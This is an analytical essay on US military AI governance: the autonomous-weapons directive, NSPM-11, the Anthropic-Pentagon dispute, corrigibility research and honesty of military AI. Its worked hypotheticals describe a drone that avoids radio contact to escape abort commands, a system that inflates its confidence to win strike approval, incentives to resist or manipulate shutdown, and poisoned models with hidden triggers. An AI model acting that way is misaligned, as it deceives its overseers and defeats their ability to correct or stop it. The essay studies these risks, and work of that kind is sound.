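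The 2023 version also defines specific target groups in more detail. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one, but a particular model of tank does not. The hypothetical drone that searches a marked area for one type of radar is therefore an autonomous weapon, even though its crew chose the area, the type of radar and the moment of launch. It would have been semi-autonomous if the crew had selected an individual radar on a screen.

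Just Security describes a case that the definition doesn't settle. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then find and attack the tanks one by one, or who would be responsible for a mistake if they did.

### Review, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check the limits on time and area, the risk to bystanders, the test results, the training and the procedures for switching functions off.

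A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. This rule could require a new review of the hypothetical drone whose software update let it choose its own route, provided somebody judged the change substantial.

In the system that the Drell panel criticised in 1990, the service that used a nuclear weapon chaired the groups that dealt with its safety. The directive's review process is stronger because the decision is made above the service. But the directive doesn't require anyone to publish the reviews, so outsiders can't tell from it how often a review has stopped a weapon.

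The exempt weapons aren't necessarily the safest. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit the exemption for supervised defence against sudden or massed attacks, and a battery in that mode shot down a US Navy F-18 in 2003. The exemption exists because of speed, which also made Patriot harder to supervise.

The directive also excludes some systems, among them munitions that an operator guides by hand through a wire. This probably covers fibre-optic drones flown by hand, a sensible exclusion because the operator never loses control. The directive also leaves out autonomous systems that are not weapons, which may include the headquarters software that finds and ranks targets. CSIS argues that the definition should cover any software that can select and engage targets once activated, whether or not it sits inside a munition. Otherwise the Pentagon could review a drone thoroughly without ever reviewing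 the software that selects its targets.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 rules excluded the legal check on a weapon from this waiver. The current rules drop that exclusion, but the change may have little effect because a separate clause still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

### The "governable" principle

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, and the 2023 directive applies them to weapons. The fifth principle, that AI should be "governable", is the closest the directive comes to requiring an off switch. It requires designers to build systems that fulfil their intended functions and have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

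The principle, like the rest of the directive, provides control from outside the system. People limit where and for how long the system operates, train its operators, approve it and keep the ability to shut it off. None of this requires corrigibility, which is a disposition in the system itself to accept correction. For a model that recognises tanks in camera images, outside control is probably enough, because the model has no plans that a shutdown would interrupt. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

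A model that makes plans is harder to control this way. The hypothetical drone that learned to prefer valleys out of radio contact has a working off switch, but the governable principle applies once a system "demonstrates" unintended behaviour, so someone first has to notice that the drone often flies in valleys. Both versions of the directive require testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". That would allow them to investigate the drone's routes, but it doesn't give them a method for finding out why the drone chose those routes.

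The rule on rapid reprogramming comes closest to what alignment researchers want. Before the military fields a weapon, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The military has a second reason to want this, because engineers who can retrain a model quickly can also keep up with an enemy's new decoys. This makes the rule easier to defend in a budget meeting than one that only helped people correct their own weapons.

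An October report by a congressional watchdog found that the Pentagon was building AI weapons and other projects that, according to officials, don't always closely follow its own guidelines (described in Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). By February 2026, the office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). A shortage of money is a poor explanation for the vacancies, because seven more salaries would cost very little by the Pentagon's standards.

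### Recalling a drone that has no radio

Under the directive, a weapon that can't finish an engagement within its limits must end it or get further input from its operator. A jammed drone can't get that input, so it has to stop. The limits therefore determine how long a drone can keep acting on the operator's last decision after losing its link.

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how much such limits reduce effectiveness. The figures below are invented to show what the reduction depends on.

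The simplest rule, default abort, is that a drone turns back whenever it loses its link. In the earlier example, the improved drone succeeds in 62 per cent of sorties, although the enemy jams four in five of them. Unjammed sorties succeed 70 per cent of the time, so if every jammed drone turns back, the overall rate falls to 0.2 × 70, or 14 per cent. That is worse than the 30 per cent achieved by the original drone, which sometimes hit its target despite jamming. The rule would also stop the force from using the resistance to jamming it had paid for.

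A reusable drone that turns back can fly again, so its owner's loss is smaller than these figures. A small one-way attack drone that aborts has to crash somewhere harmless. Aborting by default suits missions where a wrong strike would be far worse than a missed one, such as an attack near a border or a crowded town.

**Time limits.** Suppose a jammed drone has a 5 per cent chance each minute of finding and striking its target. Each minute also brings a 1 per cent chance of an event, such as a bus pulling in beside the radar, that would make the operator call off the strike for good. The table shows what happens in 100 flights.

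| Time limit | Strikes | Strikes the operator would have called off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40 | 2 |
| 20 minutes | 64 | 5 |
| 40 minutes | 87 | 11 |
| 60 minutes | 95 | 14 |

As the time limit gets longer, extra time adds fewer strikes, and a larger share of them are unwanted. Going from 10 minutes to 20 adds 24 strikes, of which about one in seven is unwanted. Going from 40 minutes to 60 adds only eight, of which nearly two in five are unwanted. A moderate limit therefore prevents many of the worst strikes while giving up fairly few useful ones, at least when the target is easy to find. The directive doesn't specify a number of minutes, because the limit only has to match what commanders and operators intend, which could be an hour.

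A geographic limit on where a drone can attack protects everyone outside the area, however long the drone flies. But the faster the target moves, the sooner it can leave the area. A radar on a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can leave a circle five kilometres in radius in under eight minutes. The commander can draw a bigger circle, but the truck could be anywhere in about 35 square kilometres after five minutes and about 560 after 20. An area that large may well contain a school or another army's trucks.

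Area limits also depend on accurate navigation. An enemy who spoofs the drone's satellite navigation could lead it out of the permitted area while its navigation system still showed it inside. Money spent on navigation that resists spoofing therefore also helps maintain human control. A time limit is less vulnerable because a simple onboard clock needs no outside signal.

The operator can also choose the exact target before the link is lost and leave the rest to the drone. The delay between approval and impact matters most with this option. With the 1 per cent figure used above, a target approved 20 minutes before impact has an 18 per cent chance of becoming one the operator would have spared. For a Ukrainian drone that locks on from a kilometre away and spends nine seconds under jamming, the chance is about 0.15 per cent.

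Having an operator approve the target at the last moment gives up almost no human control and raises the hit rate. But the operator has to see the target while the link still works. That is impossible if a jammer covers tens of kilometres or if nobody has found the target yet. The remaining options are to approve the strike earlier or to let the drone select its own target.

The pattern fits the idea that a competitive military first adopts the safety measures that least reduce its effectiveness. Ukraine has bought many systems with last-moment approval because that feature also helps it win engagements. Of the four measures, default abort would reduce effectiveness the most in a heavily jammed war, and commanders would probably resist it. The difficult cases are long searches deep in enemy territory, where the operator's information is oldest and every limit prevents the most strikes. A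 link that is harder to jam would help most there.

### The revision due in September 2026

In NSPM-11, issued on 5 June 2026, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. As of early December, no revised version appears to be public. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, or it may be late.

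President Trump's memorandum requires AI to be controllable, but in it he also told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The quotation comes from a summary by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) of a letter that Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in June. Gallego warned that shorter testing or weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in allied countries, which might then refuse to host American forces.

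He asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. Among other things, he asked:

- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous or AI-enabled systems;
- whether the Pentagon had studied how an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon, in order to turn a host country against American bases;
- what protects civilians in host countries, and whether allies had received briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory.

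The question about deliberate accidents treats a harm to outsiders as something an enemy can exploit. If the Pentagon took it seriously, the safety of foreign civilians would become a military advantage and might be funded for that reason.

No reply to Gallego appears to be public. The closest thing to one is an official's statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published in June, before the deadline. The official cited Directive 3000.09 and said that Pentagon policy keeps a person "always in the loop" for critical decisions. This misdescribes the directive, which requires appropriate human judgment that a commander can exercise before launch, and includes a procedure for approving weapons that then choose their own targets.

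The statement may accurately describe current practice. Just Security found no reports that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though it also found no official statement ruling this out. Some drones can already do more than their users let them. The Altius, a drone made by the American defence company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still has to make the final decision to strike. When policy rather than engineering keeps the operator in charge, a new policy can remove the operator without any change to the drone.

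Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He did think it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a statutory duty and explain what it involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its operation. Systems would need a fail-safe for manual control and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses.

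Read literally, the requirement for intervention and manual control is hard to reconcile with a drone that flies without a radio. The Pentagon would probably answer that a preset time limit is a way of ending an engagement. If Congress accepted that argument, the bill would add little to the directive on this point, but if Congress rejected it, the bill might outlaw some of the weapons best able to resist jamming.

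The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. The matter was still open on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to put safeguards in the bill.

Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command complicates the revision. He wants the command to have "service-like authorities" so that it can speed up the adoption of drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should start operating by 1 October 2027. Under the 2023 directive, the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies design and test autonomous weapons and certify their operators. If the new command takes over these jobs, it will be responsible both for fielding drones quickly and for checking that people can control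 them.

### British, Chinese and international rules

Britain and NATO use similar language with a different emphasis. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the standards. JSP 936, the British rulebook for military AI, calls for "appropriate human oversight", and wider British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, and for clear human responsibility.

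In these standards, the nouns matter more than the adjectives. A commander can exercise judgment before launch, and a court can assign responsibility after the strike, but oversight suggests that someone is watching between the two. A drone flying under jamming would therefore meet the American standard more easily than the British one, unless "context-appropriate" is flexible enough to permit a gap in oversight.

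In a 2018 position paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China listed the defining features of the weapons it had in mind, including the complete absence of human control and the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started. A ban on such weapons would barely restrict a military, because hardly anyone wants one. The definition would exclude the hypothetical drone with a narrow backup channel for the abort command, along with many weapons that select their own targets. The paper is also a diplomatic document, so it is weak evidence of what the Chinese armed forces require from their own equipment.

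The United States and China have agreed on human control in general terms. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to the Chinese account, reported in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), both countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Without a text, neither country has to define involvement, including whether a launch order given an hour earlier would count.

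The United Nations may produce international rules for autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing them after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the rules. The governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement.

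## Corrigibility and the dispute over who may correct a military model

The hypothetical drone has the off switch that the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons require, but it isn't corrigible, because it favours valleys where it is out of radio contact. Building a corrigible system remains an open research problem. The military also has to decide whose corrections the system should accept. The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have been in court over a version of that question since March 2026.

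### Why a system might resist correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term for an AI system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They set four conditions:

1. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the damage.
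4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

An off switch satisfies only part of the first condition. It is easy to make a simple machine stop when someone presses a button. It is harder when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking people out of pressing it, or building another system that has no button.

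Whatever its goal, such a system will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on with the goal unchanged, so it has a reason to resist correction even without a survival instinct or hostility. This holds even if the system understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because it judges the proposed change by its current goal.

Soares and colleagues put the problem in mathematical form. They give the system one score for doing its job and another for shutting down, which applies only if someone presses the button. Invented figures for the drone show how much depends on the second score. On the direct route, a completed mission is worth 10 and the drone has a 30 per cent chance of receiving an abort command. The valley route uses more fuel, so a completed mission is worth only 9, but the chance of receiving the command falls to 10 per cent. If c is the score for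 turning back when told to, the routes are worth:

Direct: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3c = 7 + 0.3c

Valley: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c

The valley wins whenever c is below 5.5. If training gave the drone nothing for a recalled flight, it wins by 8.1 to 7.

Raising c too far causes the opposite problem. Suppose the drone could also fly erratically, which cuts the value of a completed mission to 9 but alarms the operator enough to raise the chance of an abort to 60 per cent. Flying erratically is then worth 3.6 + 0.6c, which beats the direct route once c is above about 11.3. Setting c between 5.5 and 11.3 avoids both problems, but that range shrinks as influencing the operator takes less away from the mission's value. If neither trick reduced that value, only c = 10 would work.

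The drone gives up a mission worth ten when it turns back. This suggests a method called utility indifference, which compensates the system for the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The system then has nothing to gain from making a press more or less likely, at least in simple cases like this one.

Soares and colleagues found that the method still fails in two ways. A system built like this won't give up anything, however small, to keep shutdown working in the other systems it creates. If it wrote the software for a dozen drones, it would leave out the abort function to save a moment's effort. It also has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5. If it builds an arm to press its own button on tails, it values the result at 10, because the compensation depends on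 what happens when nobody presses the button, and the button now goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads.

They also rejected the more obvious remedy of penalising deception, because a system with a reason to mislead people would still look for ways the penalty didn't cover. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They thought it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot.

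### Where the research stands

The 2015 paper posed the shutdown problem but did not solve it. The problem is to build a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise does its job. Nayebi (2026) still uses these five conditions to define corrigibility, and describes it as a more neutral target than trying to specify all of human values.

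One promising idea was to make the system unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) showed that a system trying to serve a person's wishes will accept shutdown if it is uncertain what they are. But *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) showed that such a system may ignore a shutdown command if it is wrong about what people might want. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) identified another risk, that a system that accepts corrective feedback may gain by manipulating people into giving feedback that removes its restrictions.

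*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is more optimistic. It presents a way to make any goal accept updates, so the system doesn't first have to share its user's aims. It also describes two conditions that Carey and Everitt added in 2023: the system should keep people informed enough to know when to ask for a shutdown, and shutting down should not itself cause harm. Both matter for a drone, since an operator who doesn't know what is happening can't tell when to abort, and a drone that obeys a shutdown command by cutting its engine over a town could hurt people on the ground.

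Researchers don't entirely agree on how a corrigible system should behave. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right shutdown behaviour depends on the circumstances. It also drops the ban on systems encouraging shutdown, because people might want a system to do this when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

Most of this work concerns idealised agents that maximise a score. Today's language models don't fit that description as neatly, so the results are more useful as warnings about incentives than as predictions of what a particular model will do.

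### What AI Forge asks for

AI Forge is the best evidence against the claim that defence funders neglect such problems. DARPA runs the research programme with the National Science Foundation and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House had called for such a programme in its 2025 AI Action Plan. In January 2026, officials discussed priorities with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies.

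DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for prospective university teams, describes fifteen research challenges. Five concern interpretability, the science of making a model's behaviour and decisions understandable. Five concern AI control, which DARPA defines broadly as building systems that reliably carry out human intent. The other five concern adversarial robustness. Two-thirds of the challenges therefore mainly concern whether people can understand and direct their own machines, which suggests that the military does not pay only for properties an enemy tests, such as robustness.

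The first challenge under AI control comes close to corrigibility. DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and "proactively seek human intervention" when the stakes are high. It attributes many failures to training objectives that don't capture what people meant, or to models that carry a skill into a new situation but misapply it. The drone that earned reward for destroying targets but none for recalled flights is an example of the first kind of failure. DARPA also considers external guardrails too brittle by themselves, so it wants the model itself to behave more reliably. The weapons directive, by contrast, relies mostly on control from outside the model.

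Another challenge is to contain an AI agent that may not be trustworthy, even if its goals have diverged from its operator's. A third is to design tests that a capable agent can't pass merely by recognising that it is being tested, with red teams probing for deception. These are central worries in alignment research. Soares and colleagues would have preferred a system whose goals never lead it to resist correction, but funding containment as well makes sense while nobody can verify a system's goals.

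DARPA's challenge only partly matches corrigibility. A model that asks for help when it is unsure may still resist correction when it is confident and wrong, which is when people most need to correct it. DARPA also wants models to defer when their goals or constraints change, which could be read generously to include accepting a new objective. But a university team could satisfy much of the challenge with better estimates of uncertainty.

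DARPA also specifies that containment and live intervention should not degrade the mission. This is consistent with a buyer's preference for safety measures that reduce performance only slightly, although DARPA accepts that there will be trade-offs. Its position on adversarial robustness is that the benefits of models that keep learning in the field outweigh the risks. Such models could adapt quickly to an enemy, but engineers would find them harder to correct with confidence, since the model in use would no longer be the one they tested.

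In the guide, DARPA argues that private industry has underfunded these problems because they lack "immediate commercial payoff", and that public research can reduce the risk enough for companies to invest later. On this account, defence money pays for safety work that the market would not, which is almost the reverse of the usual complaint about military funding. The argument is more convincing for problems specific to the military, such as keeping an agent from leaking data between classification levels, than for making models follow instructions, which AI companies want anyway.

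AI Forge shows that officials know about these problems and want work on them, but the guide gives no budget and lists no awards, so it is unclear how much they will pay. The fifteen challenges would mean much less with $5 million in funding than with $500 million. Universities would also get access to leading models and large amounts of computing power, which could be valuable to researchers who can't otherwise afford them.

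The White House applied the same priorities more widely in June 2026. Section 5(d) of NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to prioritise research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability "in fulfillment of mission requirements, including constitutional protections". The mention of constitutional protections gives research managers grounds to fund work that protects citizens as well as missions. But the section sets no minimum for any of the four properties, so an agency could spend nearly all its research money on robustness and still claim to be following the memorandum. The whole memorandum also depends on Congress providing the money.

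### Who may make the correction

Soares and colleagues discussed corrigibility in terms of a system's programmers, and in a laboratory the people who build a system usually also run it. A military model may have a developer, a contractor that installs it, an operator, a commander and a government above them all, and these parties can disagree about whether a change is a correction or sabotage.

The White House settled much of this dispute in the government's favour. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 requires agencies to use contracts or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable it, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the rule bars the ability to do these things, a company's promise never to use a remote off switch would not be enough.

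Section 3(b) requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each one to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its advice to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements.

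In the January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that clause, the military may use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it.

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 mentions civil liberties without meaningfully protecting them. The memorandum does state that commanders remain accountable for protecting those liberties, but it leaves the government to police itself and restricts one of the few outsiders with detailed knowledge of the model.

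### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later supplied special versions for national security customers, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy was looser for the military than for civilians. The military policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

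In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called their concerns "understandable". But he said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He said that if the company did not agree within three days, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to provide services.

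Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and others. In early March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, so the legal challenges went to two courts. One of the laws concerns the risk that an "adversary" could sabotage or subvert a national security system.

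The government argues that a force can't plan a campaign around a weapon that its maker might withdraw halfway through. The maker is not elected, may not know what else is happening in the war, and may object to something legal. Even a well-meaning company is a risk if it can switch the weapon off, because a spy on its staff or a hacker in its network could do the same. In a memorandum of 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later said that the company's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction.

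Thayer (2026) argues more narrowly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But if the company supplies a critical system while reserving control over lawful uses, Thayer argues, commanders can't know what they will be able to do.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that the company had based its limits on what it knew about how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts operations. The company thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also thought that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" would be a weak limit. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At the appeal hearing in May,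 the company's lawyer argued that the government could simply decline to buy the product, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The company also submitted evidence that it had no off switch, and the government did not rebut it. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't reach it. The court's findings imply roughly this division of powers:

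| Power over the deployed model | Anthropic | The Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Train its dispositions | Yes | No |
| Limit its uses | By contract only | Can refuse the contract |
| See users' prompts | No | Yes |
| Shut it down | No | Yes |
| Produce a corrected version | Yes, by training a new model | No |
| Approve that version for use | No | Yes, after testing |

On this evidence, the arrangement already met most of the requirements in the White House's June rule. The government also changed its argument. On 17 March Michael said Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version.

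This is a more serious technical argument than the first. TrojAI's researchers couldn't guarantee that a model contains no hidden trigger, so the Pentagon's tests might miss deliberate sabotage. But that risk applies to every supplier's models, and excluding one supplier doesn't help detect a trigger in another's model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left its distrust of Anthropic as the main difference between Claude and the others.

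On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Lin found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, and that openly refusing a contract term is not sabotage. The judge accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September in the case brought under the other law, upholding that designation by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Judge Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States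 Department of War*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

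The dispute is weak evidence that the Pentagon opposes corrigibility. The two sides were arguing about permitted uses, and neither wanted a model that resists correction. The dispute may still affect safety by changing what companies are willing to say, because a buyer that can't inspect a model's dispositions relies on the developer to report problems. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could discourage open professional debate about the technology's risks.

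### A fault, an unlawful order and a captured drone

Suppose a developer learns from civilian customers that its model, which the military also uses, sometimes swaps two sets of map coordinates. The developer wants to fix the error at once, but under NSPM-11 it needs the government's approval. For a model like Claude, the fix is a whole new model that the Pentagon has to test.

Waiting for those tests is often right. Suppose the fault spoils one task in 1,000 and testing takes ten days. Waiting then loses 1 per cent of a day's work. If an untested replacement has a 5 per cent chance of ruining half a day's work before someone reverses it, the expected loss is 2.5 per cent of a day's work. The quick fix is better only if the fault spoils more than one task in 400. If the fault swaps coordinates, however, it might kill people, and the safest course is for the Pentagon to stop using the model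 for targeting immediately.

The developer can't force the Pentagon to do that, so the rule works only if the developer reports the fault promptly and an official acts on the report. An engineer's warnings about Patriot's automation had little effect before the friendly fire deaths of 2003. A company that fears for its contract may also stay quiet. A contract could require the company to report dangerous faults and require a named official to answer within a day. The government would still make the decision, and the company would not get an off switch.

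Corrigibility hardly matters in this case if the old model is static, because a static model can't resist being replaced. It would matter if the model had become an agent that helped test or install its successor, which is the situation Soares and colleagues' fourth condition covers.

If a commander tells an AI planning system to include a hospital full of patients in a list of targets, the system can refuse to draw up the list and still be corrigible, as long as it lets people switch it off or retrain it. NSPM-11 doesn't require the system to obey this unlawful order either, because the memorandum defines the chain of command as authority exercised "to accomplish a lawful objective".

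A military AI system designed to refuse unlawful orders may be bad at recognising them. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the system refuses 90 per cent of unlawful orders and 1 per cent of lawful ones. It would refuse about 101 orders in every 10,000, and fewer than 1 per cent of those refusals would be justified. A commander under attack would have good reason to want the feature removed. If the system instead paused and referred the order to a second officer or a military lawyer for confirmation, most false alarms would delay the mission by minutes without causing it to fail. That fits DARPA's aim of models that request human intervention when the stakes are high.

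A military model's refusal to follow an order would not stop a commander who also controlled its retraining, because a perfectly corrigible model would let engineers remove the refusal on the commander's instruction. Corrigibility therefore protects people from a faulty model, but protection from whoever is entitled to correct it can come only from institutions. One remedy is to bar anyone who gives the model orders from approving changes to it.

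Anthropic's veto would not have helped much in this case, because the company can't see the military's prompts. Its two restrictions also mattered mainly for uses that the government considers lawful, so the parties could disagree about autonomous weapons even if they agreed about hospitals.

If enemy troops capture a drone intact, along with its operators' codes, they can send it commands that look valid, and a drone that accepts every correction will accept theirs. A requirement that a weapon be "corrigible" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who may correct the weapon and how to verify that a correction came from them.

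If a drone's model judges whether commands are genuine, it could reject any correction as fake, since an order to abandon an attack is what an enemy would send. A separate mechanism that checks expiring codes keeps that judgement away from the system being corrected. But this mechanism cannot fully protect a model that enemies can copy, because they can eventually retrain it, whatever its original training. Kennedy's advisers met the same limit with coded locks on nuclear weapons, which could not fully protect a stolen warhead.

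The rules can also depend on the type of order. A drone could accept an order to stop after a simple check but require much stronger proof before accepting a new target or objective. However, an enemy who can fake the stop order can ground a whole fleet, which may be cheaper than jamming it. Making the stop order harder to fake also makes it harder for a friendly operator with damaged equipment to call off a strike on a bus.

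An enemy can test this weakness every day, unlike the drone's tendency to favor valleys. Militaries therefore have their own reasons to pay for verifying who is giving a command, even if they don't pay to find out whether the machine is disposed to accept it.

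## Honesty towards commanders and deception of enemies

Codes can show that an order to a drone came from its own side, but not that the drone's reply is honest. The invented drone that reported 95 per cent confidence in a target, when its own model's estimate was 55 per cent, would pass every check on who sent the message. Military buyers ask for truthful AI, but their documents don't separate honesty from several other properties, and a vendor can supply most of those without it.

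### Accuracy, calibration, honesty and neutrality

| Property | What a tester compares |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The system's answer with the facts |
| Calibration | Its stated confidence with how often it turns out to be right |
| Honesty | Its answer with what it represents as true |
| Political neutrality | Its answers to questions that differ only in their political slant |

A system is calibrated if, at each level of confidence, its reports are right as often as it says they will be. For example, 70 per cent of the reports it makes with 70 per cent confidence should be correct. An accurate system can be badly calibrated. Suppose one system identifies 90 of 100 vehicles correctly but reports 99 per cent confidence every time. Another identifies only 80 correctly, but it reports 98 per cent confidence for 50 vehicles, of which it gets 49 right, and 62 per cent for the other 50, of which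 it gets 31 right. If a commander strikes whenever the reported confidence is above 95 per cent and otherwise sends an aircraft for a second look, the more accurate system leads to ten wrong strikes and the calibrated one leads to one.

A calibrated system can still be dishonest. Suppose training rewarded a system for approved strikes, and the commander approves any strike for which the system reports more than 75 per cent confidence that the target is real. The system examines 100 vehicles and can tell that 80 are real and 20 are plywood decoys, but it reports 80 per cent confidence for each one. The commander then attacks all 100, including the 20 that the system had recognised as decoys. Because 80 per cent of the targets are real, a test that only compares confidence with outcomes would find the system perfectly calibrated.

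Political neutrality is less closely related to honesty than the other two are. A planning model could be even-handed about tax policy and still mislead a general about fuel. A model with a political slant might internally represent its slanted answers as true, in which case it is biased but honest.

### What defence buyers ask for

In the January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth gave the Pentagon's central AI office 90 days, until 9 April, to establish "benchmarks for model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion". No such benchmarks appear to be public as of early December, so it is unclear whether they exist or what they measure. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, repeats that the strategy emphasised objectivity as a criterion.

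The criterion is hard to apply to the questions commanders ask. *Tech leader*, from the Washington think tank R Street, includes the objection that military AI needs factually accurate outputs, but nobody has explained what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets. Testers have no answer key for a rival leader's plans, but they could score calibration over several hundred such forecasts once the outcomes were known. They could also test honesty without knowing the facts, by comparing a system's answers with its own beliefs.

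The document that contains Hegseth's order also makes the Department of War's 30-day deadline for new models a "primary procurement criterion". The deadline will probably influence more purchases than the order's standard, because it is easy to check and nobody has published the standard.

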